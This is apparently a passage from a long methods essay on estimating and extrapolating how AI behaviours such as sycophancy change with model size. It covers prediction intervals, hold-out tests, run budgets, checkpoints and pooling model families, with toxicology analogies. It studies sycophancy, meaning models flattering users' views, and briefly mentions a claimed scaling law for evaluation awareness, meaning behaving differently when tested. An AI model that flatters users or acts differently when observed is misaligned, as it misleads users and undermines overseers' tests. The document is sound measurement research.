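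With few models, the prior can determine much of the answer. The five *SycoPhantasy* models without LFM2-VL give a slope of −12.3 with a standard error of 7.0, treated here as known for simplicity. If every slope is equally plausible beforehand, the 95% interval runs from −26 to 1. A bell-curve prior centered on zero gives −19 to 3 if its standard deviation is 10 points, and −12 to 4 if it is 5 points. Across these three priors, the middle of the interval moves from −12 to −4 on the same data.

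A paper that reports a Bayesian interval from only a few model sizes should show the result under at least two priors. A prior for the noise is easier to defend than one for the slope, because analysts can base it on repeated training runs of similar models.

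## Extrapolating to larger models

A fitted curve predicts a value for any model size, including untested ones. A standard formula can estimate how much the noise in the tested models adds to the forecast's error, but not whether the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. To judge that, researchers have to look at how past forecasts turned out and test their own.

### The interval for a new model

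For a straight line, the 95% prediction interval for one new model is

a + bx\* ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x\* − x̄)² / S), where S = Σ(x − x̄)²

Here a + bx\* is the line's height at the new model's log size, x\*, s is the typical scatter of the n tested models around the line, and t is the critical value for n − 2 degrees of freedom, as in the slope test.

The 1 under the square root represents the new model's own scatter, which would remain even if we knew the true line exactly. The 1/n represents the error in the line's overall height. The last term represents the error in its slope. It is zero at the average log size, x̄, and grows with the square of the distance from there, because an error in slope moves the line further off as the distance increases. Dividing by S makes this distance relative to the spread of the tested sizes, so a series with a wide range gives tighter forecasts. Without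 the 1, the formula gives the confidence interval for the line itself.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho et al., 2026) explains that a straight-line forecast is also a weighted sum of the measured results. For four evenly spaced sizes and a forecast one step beyond the largest, the weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from smallest to largest. If the largest model's result is 4 points too high, the forecast is also 4 points too high. The same error in the smallest model's result makes the forecast 2 points too low, and the second-smallest model's result has no effect. For a forecast two steps beyond the largest size, the weights are −0.8, −0.1, 0.6 and 1.3, so any error in the largest model's result is magnified in the forecast.

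### A rate of minus 3%

The six vision-language models in *SycoPhantasy* have an average log size of 0.58, which corresponds to about 3.8 billion parameters, and S is 1.11. At 70 billion parameters, the three terms under the square root are 1, 0.17 and 1.45, so more than half of the variance comes from the distance from the average log size. The interval extends 7.6 points on each side of the prediction (2.78 × 1.69 × 1.62).

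| Parameters (billions) | Predicted sycophancy rate | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9% | 9.7% to 20.1% |
| 8 (largest tested) | 8.0% | 2.7% to 13.3% |
| 20 | 3.4% | −2.6% to 9.5% |
| 70 | −2.8% | −10.4% to 4.8% |
| 405 | −11.5% | −21.9% to −1.1% |

At 405 billion parameters, every value in the interval is negative, which is impossible for a rate. The formula accounts for error in the line's height and slope, but it assumes that the trend is straight. The true trend must leave the line before 40 billion parameters, where the line reaches zero, but the data don't show whether that happens at, say, 9 billion or 30 billion.

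The negative rate is a useful warning, but many bad extrapolations come without one. If the rates had fallen from 62% to 48% instead of from 22% to 8%, the same linear fit would have predicted about 37% at 70 billion parameters, which looks reasonable but has no better evidence behind it. Reporting only the possible part of the interval, from 0% to 5%, would be worse than reporting all of it, because it would hide a sign that the curve is wrong and make the forecast look precise.

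The forecast also depends heavily on LFM2-VL, the one small model, which has a weight of −0.89. If its rate had been 5 points lower, the prediction at 70 billion parameters would have been 4.5 points higher, at about 1.7%, which would have looked plausible. Without LFM2-VL, the interval extends about 25 points on each side instead of 7.6.

### Curves that stay above zero

A logistic curve keeps predicted rates between 0% and 100%. The simplest way to get an interval for its predictions is to fit a straight line to the log odds of the six rates, calculate the interval on that scale, and convert it back to percentages. This gives a predicted rate of 3.5% at 70 billion parameters, with an interval from 1.2% to 9.7%.

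The result looks much more sensible, but the interval is this narrow only because the curve assumes that the log odds keep falling at a constant rate. Other curves fit the six models about as well but give different answers. A power law with its floor at zero gives 4.1%. The best-fitting Emax curve gives 2.7%, and another Emax curve, which fits nearly as well as the power law, levels off near 6%.

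Adding a squared term makes the prediction intervals at 70 billion parameters much wider. For the straight line on percentages, the interval grows from 7.6 points on each side to about 50. For the line on log odds, it grows from 1.2%–9.7% to a range from practically zero to about 90%. These six models can't rule out a steep rise beyond the tested range, so the original log-odds interval is narrow mostly because that fit leaves out the squared term.

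### How forecasts of loss have done

Forecasts of pretraining loss have the best record. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted a power law with a floor to models from 4 to 34 million parameters, then forecast the loss of a 268-million-parameter model, eight times the largest size in the fit. The typical error was about 0.004 bits per character.

This accuracy required very thorough tuning at each size. Tuning means searching for good hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 randomly chosen settings per size, the power law wasn't visible. With 64 it was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need the most tuning, since only 7.9% of random settings brought a model with 4 million parameters within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Developers who give every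 size the same small amount of tuning will therefore handicap their small models most, and the trend will look steeper than it is.

Early scaling research ran into this problem. Two of the most influential studies disagreed about whether developers should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training data or at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues recount that the advice to increase parameters faster led companies to train early large models on too little text. Later work traced the disagreement to choices that mostly affect small models, including how to count embedding tables and how to tune models of each size.

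Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. The researchers compared independent estimates of the power law, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed near the data and diverged beyond it. The main reason was uncertainty about the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Small models' losses are so far above the floor that they barely help to estimate it, but a long-range forecast depends almost entirely on its value.

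This uncertainty can affect practical choices, such as where to put normalization layers, which keep a network's internal values in a stable range. The same paper compares two placements. The design that did worse in the tested range eventually overtakes the other if each has its own floor, but never does if both have the same floor. The researchers couldn't tell from the data which assumption was right, so they based their recommendation on the tested range and on how easy each design was to tune.

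A behavior that levels off raises the same problem, usually with far less data. Someone who fits a curve with a ceiling to one run at each of six sizes is estimating the least certain part of the curve from only six data points.

### Forecasts of task performance

Trends in task performance are less regular than trends in loss. For *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) went back to the results of an earlier study that had tested language models on 46 tasks. They plotted each task's score against the models' loss and sorted the plots by shape. On 18 tasks, or 39%, performance improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 fell into five groups:

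- **Inverse:** performance got worse as loss improved.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the trend changed direction.
- **Noisy:** performance improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- **Trendless:** there was no visible relation.
- **Breakthrough:** performance stayed low and then rose sharply, in an S-shape that is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

The 39% is the share of tasks with a regular curve over the tested range. The share of forecasts that came true could be lower if some of those curves bend beyond that range. The tasks were standard benchmarks of ability. Nobody has a comparable figure for behaviors like sycophancy, where developers' tuning plays a larger part, and I expect it to be no higher.

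Whether a task showed a regular trend also depended on the details of the experiment. A second study included ten of the same tasks, and the paper shows three whose trends differed between the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the trend changed direction in one study but was regular in the other, which offered a different number of answer choices. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A regular trend in someone else's experiment is therefore weak support for extrapolating from one's own.

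The ranking of two methods can also reverse as models get larger. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training models on images and text, CLIP and MaMMUT. CLIP had lower error at small scales, but MaMMUT overtook it between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>11</sup> billion operations of compute. This happened with all three training datasets. A team that had tested only small models would have chosen CLIP, even though it does worse at larger scales.

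### Better forecasts, and what they need

The CLIP study also includes a successful forecast. A curve fitted to training runs with at most 3 billion image-text pairs predicted that a CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion would correctly classify 79.6% of images on ImageNet, a standard test, with an interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. Another group had already measured 79.2%. This is good evidence that such curves can work, but the result was public before the forecast, and the interval was a confidence interval for the curve, which leaves out the extra 1 for a new model's scatter. Nezhurina and colleagues also had far more data than a typical behavioral study, because they combined up to 15 model designs with 11 amounts of training data.

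Researchers can also forecast in two steps, from size to loss and from loss to behavior. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. If a small model trained for longer reaches the loss of a larger one, researchers can therefore test the small model to learn roughly how the larger one would behave.

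The check works only for losses that some model has already reached. A model larger than all the others will usually have a lower loss than any of them, so the second step is again an extrapolation. The relation between loss and behavior can also change direction, and it no longer holds when the training data change. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. That later stage teaches an assistant to be helpful and honest, so it probably has a large effect on sycophancy.

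More flexible curves can help as well. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken power law to several inputs at once, such as model size, data and training steps. Its formula extrapolated better than earlier formulas and simplified versions of itself on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. In one language comparison, its typical error was 0.8%, compared with about 6% for an older formula. But another curve did better on the other 9 image tasks, and an analyst can't know beforehand which tasks those will be.

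The researchers varied the number of points in the fit from 9 to 900 and report accurate extrapolation from a small number. A behavioral study might have about nine points, but the task here was an artificial puzzle about whether a few hidden bits add up to an even or odd number. In other plots of the same task, each point is an average over more than 100 training runs. If the nine points were averages of the same kind, they represent over 900 runs, and points from nine single runs would be much noisier.

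Caballero and colleagues found in a simulation that, even without noise, their curve could predict the trend after a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the break. More runs at the same model sizes therefore can't reveal a break far beyond those sizes. Such breaks may explain several of the declines in the Inverse Scaling Prize that reversed only in PaLM's 540-billion-parameter model.

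### When a trend over time changes pace

Trends over calendar time can break too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the 13 models in it for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All the losses were measured on the same body of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026, it fell by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In nine months at the new pace, loss fell by about 0.117, compared with the 0.017 expected at the old pace. A forecaster who extrapolated from more than three years of steady data at the end of 2025 would have badly underestimated the drop.

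Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier break in a trend. The best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began at about the time reasoning models appeared.

A trend that breaks when plotted against release date may still hold when plotted against model size, because models released at different times also differ in their data, training methods and budgets. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and extra computing power almost at once. If so, loss could have followed the same curve against compute throughout, while the models moved along it much faster after the fix. The acceleration would then be no reason to distrust scaling curves for loss,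 but it would still make forecasts based on release date wrong.

Suppose sycophancy rises with model size under a fixed training recipe, but companies train harder against it every year. Sycophancy could then fall with release date even as models grew. A series that spans several generations mixes these two trends, so extrapolating from it to a larger model assumes that size and training policy will keep changing together.

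### Extrapolating to low doses

Toxicologists face the same difficulty when they estimate risks at low doses. People often breathe far less of a chemical than laboratory animals do, and the risk at such doses may be too small to measure in 50 mice. The next table compares three common dose-response curves fitted by maximum likelihood to the lung tumor data from the cumene study, with the control group's 8% as the background rate.

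| | 125 ppm | 250 ppm | 500 ppm | Extra risk at 1 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed tumor rate | 62% | 84% | 92% | Not tested |
| Weibull curve | 64% | 81% | 93% | 2.7% |
| Log-logistic curve | 63% | 82% | 93% | 0.10% |
| Log-probit curve | 63% | 82% | 93% | 0.006% |

At the tested doses, the curves differ by less than 2 percentage points, and 50 mice per group are too few to tell which is right. At 1 part per million, the highest estimate is an extra tumor in about 1 mouse in 37, more than 400 times the lowest estimate of about 1 in 16,000.

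Toxicologists have an advantage when they extrapolate to low doses, because the control group fixes the response at zero dose and all three curves have to meet there. When we extrapolate to larger models, the only constraint is that the rate must stay between 0% and 100%.

Regulators generally set a safe limit without trying to pick the true curve. They take the lower bound on the benchmark dose and apply a rule chosen in advance, such as dividing by a fixed safety factor. The rule is deliberately cautious and isn't meant to estimate the risk at low doses. AI developers could use similar rules for a harmful behavior, for example by planning for the upper bound of a forecast plus a fixed margin. Such a rule would be a decision about how much risk to accept, so calling it a forecast would be misleading.

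### Holding out the largest model

Researchers can test a curve by fitting it to all but the largest model and then predicting that model's result. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) recommend this check along with repeated seeds, because a fitted exponent describes only one model family over the fitted range.

Guo and colleagues tested how closely the sentence preferences of six Pythia models match people's. The 12-billion-parameter model's correlation with human judgments was 0.78. The table shows what three methods would have forecast for it from the smaller models. The last column repeats the result of the largest model in the fit.

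| Sizes in the fit (billions) | Tenfold steps to 12 billion | Straight line (95% interval) | Curve with a ceiling | No further change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 to 6.9 (five models) | 0.24 | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.94) | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 0.16 to 2.8 (four models) | 0.63 | 0.87 (0.73 to 1.00) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.16 to 1 (three models) | 1.08 | 0.92 (0.84 to 1.00) | 0.89 | 0.69 |

At every distance, the straight line predicted less accurately than assuming no change, even though the correlation does rise with size. The curve with a ceiling was very accurate over short distances, but when fitted to three models it missed by 0.11, because the bend had barely begun at 1 billion parameters. The comparison also unfairly favors this curve, because the idea of a ceiling came from the results for all six models.

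The line's intervals contain the true value in the first two rows, but they are so wide that almost any plausible result would have fallen inside them. The interval in the last row does not contain the true value. It is narrow because the three correlations happen to lie so close to a straight line that the estimated scatter is about 0.002, less than the rounding error in the published figures.

A hold-out test for a behavioral trend could go as follows.

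1. **Write down the forecast first.** Ideally, researchers choose the curve and publish the forecast and its prediction interval before they test the largest model. If they already have the result, they should report the forecast from every curve they considered.
2. **Leave a real gap.** In *SycoPhantasy*, holding out the largest model would test a step from 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is almost no extrapolation. Holding out the two or three largest models tests a longer distance but leaves fewer points for the fit.
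3. **Score the forecast in three ways.** Report the error in percentage points, whether the result fell inside the interval, and whether the curve beat the assumption of no change. If the interval is wider than any difference that would matter in practice, a hit means little.
4. **Use separate models for choosing and scoring.** If the held-out result helps to choose the curve, it can no longer test it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the researchers fitted curves to sizes up to 34 million parameters, made their choices with 67 and 134 million, and kept 268 million for the final score. With six sizes or fewer, a second model family can take the place of the final test.
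5. **Repeat the test.** One good forecast may be luck. Over many behaviors and families, about 19 in 20 results should fall inside the 95% intervals. Extra families are more informative here than extra behaviors from the same models.
6. **Refit with all the models and limit the claim to the distance tested.** A successful forecast from 2.8 to 12 billion parameters covers a factor of 4.3. After refitting, the same factor extends the claim from 12 to about 51 billion, for models with the same training recipe. For *SycoPhantasy*, the step from 7 to 8 billion would extend it to about 9 billion, so a forecast for 70 billion would be untested over nearly the whole distance.

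## Designing a study that tells more

Researchers who can still choose their models can spend a fixed budget on more sizes, more training runs per size, a wider range of sizes, or more model families. The best choice depends on the question, because the design that measures a slope most precisely may give no information about the curve's shape.

### Six training runs

Suppose a budget covers six training runs over a hundredfold range, say from 0.1 to 10 billion parameters, and runs of the same size differ with a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the tenfold slope is again s/√S, where S is the sum of the runs' squared distances from the average log size. With three runs at each end of the range, every run is one tenfold step from that average, so S = 6 and the error is 0.41s.

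In the table, "bend" means the gap at the midpoint between a fitted quadratic and the straight line joining its ends. All four designs leave four degrees of freedom after fitting a straight line, and the last two columns show where those degrees of freedom come from.

| Design | Slope error | Slope needed for significance if s is 3 points | Bend error | From repeated runs | From gaps between sizes and the line |
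|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs at each end | 0.41s | 3.4 | Can't be estimated | 4 | 0 |
| Two runs at each of three sizes | 0.50s | 4.2 | 0.87s | 3 | 1 |
| Four sizes, with two runs at each end | 0.49s | 4.1 | 0.97s | 2 | 2 |
| Six sizes, one run each | 0.60s | 5.0 | 1.02s | 0 | 4 |

Three runs at each end of the size range give the most precise slope but no check on the trend's shape. If a behavior rose to a peak at 1 billion parameters and then fell back, this design would show a flat line. Two runs at each of three sizes give a less precise slope, but the differences within each pair measure noise whatever the trend's shape. The three pairs provide three degrees of freedom for estimating noise, which leaves one for testing lack of fit, that is, whether the middle size lies off the line.

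Six evenly spaced sizes best show where a trend bends. They can place a sudden jump within a factor of 2.5 in model size, while three sizes can place it only within a factor of 10. But six sizes don't measure a simple, symmetrical bend any better than three, and without repeated runs the analyst can't tell a real wiggle from a lucky run. Neither design can reliably detect a small bend. If s is 3 points, a bend has to reach about 8 points to be significant using three sizes with repeated runs, and about 10 using six sizes run once each.

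For a first study of a behavior whose scaling trend has an unknown shape, I would choose four model sizes, with two runs at the smallest and largest and one at each size in between. This estimates the slope slightly more precisely than two runs at each of three sizes, and the two intermediate sizes can reveal a bend. A bad run tilts the fitted line most when it is at either end, and repeating those sizes lets us detect one by comparing the two runs.

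Widening the range of model sizes helps more than adding runs. Spreading the same six sizes over a thousandfold range reduces the slope error from 0.60s to 0.40s. Achieving the same reduction within the original range would take more than twice as many runs. This advantage holds only if the trend stays straight over the wider range. Adding smaller models widens the range with little compute, but they may be unable to do the task at all, and they are further from the large models that people usually ask about.

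### When large models cost more

Training compute grows with the square of model size if developers increase the training text in proportion to the parameters. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with 1 billion parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. If model sizes span a hundredfold range, the largest model takes 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

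Three runs at each end take as much compute as 3.0 of the largest runs, two runs at each of three sizes take 2.0, and six single sizes take only 1.2. A team could therefore train the whole six-size series twice with 2.4. The slope error would be 0.42s, almost the same as with three runs at each end, and the team would also have two runs at every size and could see the shape of the trend.

Repeat runs of the smallest model take almost no extra compute. With one run at each end of the size range, the slope error is 0.71s, where s is the noise in a single run. Nine more runs of the smallest model reduce the error to 0.52s and add about 0.1% to the total compute. Further small runs hardly help, because the noise in the single large run keeps the error above 0.50s. In general, the most efficient number of runs at a size is proportional to |w| × s / √c, where w is that size's weight in the estimate,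 s is the noise at that size and c is the compute per run.

However, scores may vary more or less between runs of a large model than between runs of a small one. Suppose researchers train the smallest model ten times and the largest once, and assume that the standard deviation between runs is the same for both. If the true standard deviation is 3 points for the smallest model and 6 points for the largest, they will find a significant difference in about 27% of studies where size has no effect, instead of 5%. At least one repeat should therefore be near the top of the size range. In the six-size series, a second run at 4 billion parameters takes only 16% as much compute as a second run at 10 billion.

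When each run takes little compute, researchers can repeat all of them. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, trained each model five times and evaluated the average of the five models' predictions. Averaged predictions usually have lower error than a typical single model, so a curve fitted to their errors describes groups of five models rather than single models. A behavioral study should score each run separately and then average the scores, which also preserves information about how much scores vary between runs.

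Small models also need the most tuning. Lourie and colleagues worked out how to divide tuning runs among four model sizes to minimize the error of a forecast one step beyond the largest. In their example, a run at each size takes four times as much compute as a run at the size below. The largest size should get about four fifths as many runs as the next largest, which is about three times as much compute. The second-smallest size has no weight in the forecast, so it gets only one run. They have not yet tested this plan in an experiment.

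### Choosing the next run

Researchers don't have to fix the whole list of runs at the start. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, describe a method that chooses one run at a time:

1. Run a few of the cheapest experiments and fit the curve from many starting points, keeping every version that fits plausibly.
2. For each possible next run, estimate how much its result would reduce the uncertainty at the large scale of interest. The uncertainty includes both the error within each fitted curve and the disagreement between curves.
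3. Divide that reduction by the run's cost, raised to the power 0.4 so that cost doesn't dominate, and carry out the run with the highest score.
4. Refit and repeat until the budget runs out.

On eight collections of scaling experiments, the method was often nearly as accurate as a fit to all the data, at about 10% of the cost. Li and colleagues also found that forecasts from the runs it selected had an average R² of 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the most expensive half of the runs and 0.32 for the cheapest half.

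These collections contained between 36 and 2,702 candidate runs, so 10% of the budget could still cover many small models. The method also depends on the chosen type of curve. Li and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable if an abrupt change lies beyond the pilot runs and the curve can't represent it. For a behavior whose scaling trend has an unknown shape, I would use their scores to choose some of the runs and reserve at least one for a size that looks uninformative under the current curve.

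### How many doses toxicologists recommend

Toxicologists have traditionally used a few doses with many animals at each. The large groups make comparisons between each dose and the control group more powerful, but this design is less suited to curve fitting. The UK Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* recommends multiple dose levels rather than large numbers of animals in only a few groups.

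Slob, Moerbeek and colleagues (2004), in *A Statistical Evaluation of Toxicity Study Designs*, used simulations to compare many designs. Using more doses reduced the risk of placing them all badly and limited the effect of a systematic error in one group. But when measurements were very noisy, designs with more dose groups were more likely to miss the response, and Slob and colleagues suggest six groups as a compromise. They also call it bad practice to leave out high doses to improve the fit at low ones. Dropping the smallest or largest model because the others fit a line better is the same mistake.

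In EFSA's guidance on benchmark doses, More and colleagues require at least four doses, including the control, because the standard curves have four parameters. They make an exception when prior information can stand in for a missing dose. They also propose checking that the study has at least three distinguishable levels of response: low, intermediate and high. If only the control differs from the other groups, the study has probably missed the doses where the change happens.

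A series of models can skip the sizes at which a behavior changes. If the behavior occurs on 20% of prompts at 1 billion parameters and on about 50% at 3, 8 and 70 billion, another run at 70 billion won't show where the rise took place between 1 and 3 billion, but a model with 1.7 billion parameters might.

A mathematically optimal design can perform poorly when the guesses behind it are wrong. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026), in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, studied S-shaped curves with four parameters. The optimal design splits the observations equally among four doses: the control, the maximum, and one on either side of the dose expected to produce half the maximum effect. But if the true half-effect dose is 6.4 times the guess and the curve is 1.6 times as steep as expected, the design's efficiency drops below 30%, so it needs more than three times as many observations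 as a design based on the correct values.

They recommend ten doses instead. Eight are spread around the guessed half-effect dose, each about 2.7 times the one before. Each of these gets 7.6% of the observations, and the other two, the control and the maximum dose, get 19.6% each. This design is 87% efficient if the guess is right. Its efficiency averages 73% across the range of wrong guesses they considered, compared with 47% for the four-dose design.

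Few teams could copy this with language models. The eight middle doses alone span a factor of about 1,100. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider calculate that taking two observations at each of these doses would require 28 observations in total, including six at the maximum dose. In cell cultures, all 28 would fill only part of one laboratory plate, but with language models, the six at the maximum would each be a training run of the largest model. Their advice to spread the doses beyond the expected turning point and put extra observations at the ends is still useful, and the four-size design above does both on a small scale.

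*Optimal experimental designs for dose–response studies with continuous endpoints* describes several areas of preclinical and clinical drug development where the same theory fits well, but reports that practical studies very rarely use it.

### Five models and their checkpoints

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) give the best-known advice specific to language models in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected training records for 485 models, fitted more than 1,000 scaling curves for loss, and tested how well each curve predicted the loss of the largest model in its family. A good curve's prediction was off by about 4%, roughly as much as changing the random seed can change the loss. Predictions that assumed the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one were off by 18% on average.

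Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet" and say that more would make the results more robust. Models closer in size to the target generally gave better forecasts, but the effect was weak, and a single unusual model could spoil a fit. For example, adding the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model made some forecasts worse, and cross-validation within the family didn't identify it as the problem. They therefore prefer several different sizes to several seeds of one size, since each model of a new size also has a new seed. They leave open how best to space the sizes.

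We can't apply the number five directly to a behavior. Their formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens has five fitted values:

loss = floor + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

Five finished models alone would leave no degrees of freedom. The method works because each training run also produces many checkpoints, which show how loss falls as the number of training tokens (D) grows. Using these checkpoints improved the forecasts substantially, as long as the researchers dropped the earliest ones. For some models, including OPT and Pythia, leaving out checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

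Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run is not equivalent to a finished model trained on less text. Lourie and colleagues corrected for this by taking eight checkpoints from each run and training each a little further while lowering the learning rate. This gave them eight finished models with much less compute than eight full runs. Finishing the checkpoints this way reduced the squared error of their forecasts by 98%.

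They also favor a few well-separated sizes over many close together. In their comparison of two network designs, they used only three sizes, two to fit the curve and one to check it. But they trained at least 128 models at each size and already had good reason to expect a power law. Training more sizes is worth more when each size has only one run and the shape of the curve is unknown.

All the checkpoints from one run have the same number of parameters, so even a properly finished checkpoint doesn't add a new model size. The checkpoints also share their starting values and most of their training. If the run happens to produce an unusually agreeable model, most of its later checkpoints will probably be agreeable too. Measuring several of them is like weighing the same mouse every week in a toxicology study. More and colleagues warn that ignoring this repetition makes standard errors too small.

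If m checkpoints from one run have a correlation of r with each other, they provide as much information about the average run of that size as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent runs. Ten checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent runs, and treating them as ten gives a standard error about a third of its proper size. The safe approach is to average the last few checkpoints into one result per run, or to fit a curve that includes a separate random deviation for each run.

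Developers usually publish checkpoints from pretraining, but the sycophancy that researchers want to study appears in the finished assistant. Researchers would have to give every checkpoint the same post-training before comparing them.

### Pooling model families

When each family has only two or three sizes, fitting one line to all the models can reverse the trend found within each family. Suppose family A shows a behavior on 30% of prompts at 1 billion parameters and 20% at 10 billion, while family B shows it on 50% at 10 billion and 40% at 100 billion. The behavior falls by 10 points per tenfold increase in size in both families, but a single line through the four points rises by 5 because family B's models are larger on average and show the behavior more often.

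Giving each family its own height fixes this. A hierarchical curve also gives each family its own slope:

y = a<sub>f</sub> + b<sub>f</sub>x + noise

The slopes b<sub>f</sub> vary around an overall average with a standard deviation of τ, which the analyst estimates from the data. If τ is small, the fit pulls the families' estimated slopes toward the average, so the other families' results help estimate the slope of a family with noisy results. If τ is large, each family's estimate stays close to the slope its own data would give.

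Adding model families is the best use of a budget when the claim is about language models in general. Suppose run-to-run noise is 3 points and true slopes vary between families with a standard deviation of 4. Six sizes from one family estimate the general slope with an error of 4.4 points, most of which comes from the choice of family. Three families with two sizes each, a hundredfold apart, reduce the error to 2.6. The 95% interval is still about 11 points on each side, because three slopes leave only two degrees of freedom. Six families with two sizes each narrow it to about 5 points on each side, and researchers who test released models can often include that many.

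Pooling misleads most when families differ in direction. Suppose three families have slopes of 8, 2 and −7, each with a standard error of 2.1. The behavior clearly increases with size in one family and clearly decreases in another, but the average slope is 1. If the analyst assumes that all the families share one slope, the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 3.4, which suggests that size has little effect. Allowing for differences between families gives an interval from about −18 to 20, which correctly shows that we can learn almost nothing about a typical family from these data. The claimed power law for evaluation awareness, which later tests on other families did not support, shows the same risk.

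A hierarchical curve doesn't remove this danger when there are few families. The simplest way to estimate τ² is to subtract the error variance of the slopes from their observed variance. If the true τ is as large as the standard error of each slope, this estimate is zero or negative in 39% of studies with three families, and the analysis then treats the families as having the same slope. Plotting each family's slope with its own interval is a good safeguard.

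Toxicologists pool data under stricter conditions. More and colleagues describe combining data from groups such as male and female animals, when the studies measured the same effect in a similar way, and then checking whether the groups need separate benchmark doses. Doing this for language models would require at least using the same prompts and scoring rule for every model family.

Researchers can also borrow part of a scaling curve from other model families. Choshen and colleagues took the size term of their formula from earlier work and estimated the rest from the new family. For OLMo, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model within 1%. For OPT, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37%, 25% and 15% when based on models with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. The method failed for T5-Pile, which has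 a different architecture. Predictions that use a borrowed size term can therefore be very accurate or badly wrong, and researchers can't tell which from a single model in the new family.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) takes pooling further, using about 100 public models without training any. It summarizes each model's benchmark results as scores on a few measures of general capability. Model families may differ in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability, but models with the same capabilities should perform alike on other tasks. The method used simpler tests to predict precisely how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents.

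That assumption is plausible for skills but doubtful for sycophancy. Two equally capable assistants can differ greatly in how readily they agree with users, because their developers trained them differently. An observational curve could still show whether sycophancy and capability are correlated among released models, but not what would happen if a developer made one of those models larger and changed nothing else.

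### What to fix in advance and what to report

Before collecting results, researchers should decide which question the study will answer and what slope would be large enough to matter. They can then use the expected noise to check whether the planned runs could detect such a slope. They should also write down the axis, the score, the candidate curves, the model sizes, the number of runs, how they will combine model families, and the rules for excluding a model. A rule such as "exclude any run whose training loss spikes" is easy to defend if it was written before the behavioral results came in.

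More and colleagues advise against changing the settings afterwards to narrow an interval, for example by raising the benchmark response or adding a more informative prior. The same applies to adding or dropping a model after seeing the plot. If a new model is clearly necessary, the report should give the results with and without it.

A report on a behavioral scaling trend should include:

1. **Every run.** List its size, family, seed, number of training tokens and post-training, with its own score. An average for each size hides the noise.
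2. **The number of independent units.** State how many families, sizes and training runs there are, separately from the number of prompts and checkpoints.
3. **The source of the noise estimate.** Say whether it comes from repeated runs, from scatter around the curve or from another study, and give its degrees of freedom.
4. **The slope with its interval,** for each family and for any pooled estimate. Include the spread between families and the result without the model that has the most leverage.
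5. **The fitting procedure.** Several sets of parameters can fit a curved trend equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the choice of optimizer, the program that searches for the best fit, then determines which set comes out. Name the optimizer, the measure of error it minimized and the number of starting points. In one example from Li and colleagues, 2,048 starting points led to many separate solutions, and a good fit to the cheap runs did not reliably mean a good forecast for the expensive ones.
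6. **Everything left out.** Give the reason for each excluded model, prompt or run, and list the other behaviors, scores and curves that the researchers tried.
7. **The range of the claim.** State the smallest and largest sizes tested, and label any statement about larger models as a forecast.

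## Does sycophancy rise with size? One claim judged from start to finish

The claim that larger models are more sycophantic comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. Recent papers still repeat it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes sycophancy as a behavior that can worsen with scale, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites a follow-up on Google's PaLM models as evidence that scaling increases it on subjective questions. Most newer comparisons across model sizes suggest the opposite, but they mostly use a different test. They measure whether a model gives up a correct fact, while the earlier work measured whether it agrees with an opinion, so the two kinds of evidence need separate verdicts.

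### The 2022 claim

In the 2022 test, a user gives a short biography, states a view on politics, philosophy or language research, and asks the model to choose between two answers. Neither answer is objectively correct. The score is the share of choices that match the user's view, so a model that ignores the user scores about 50%.

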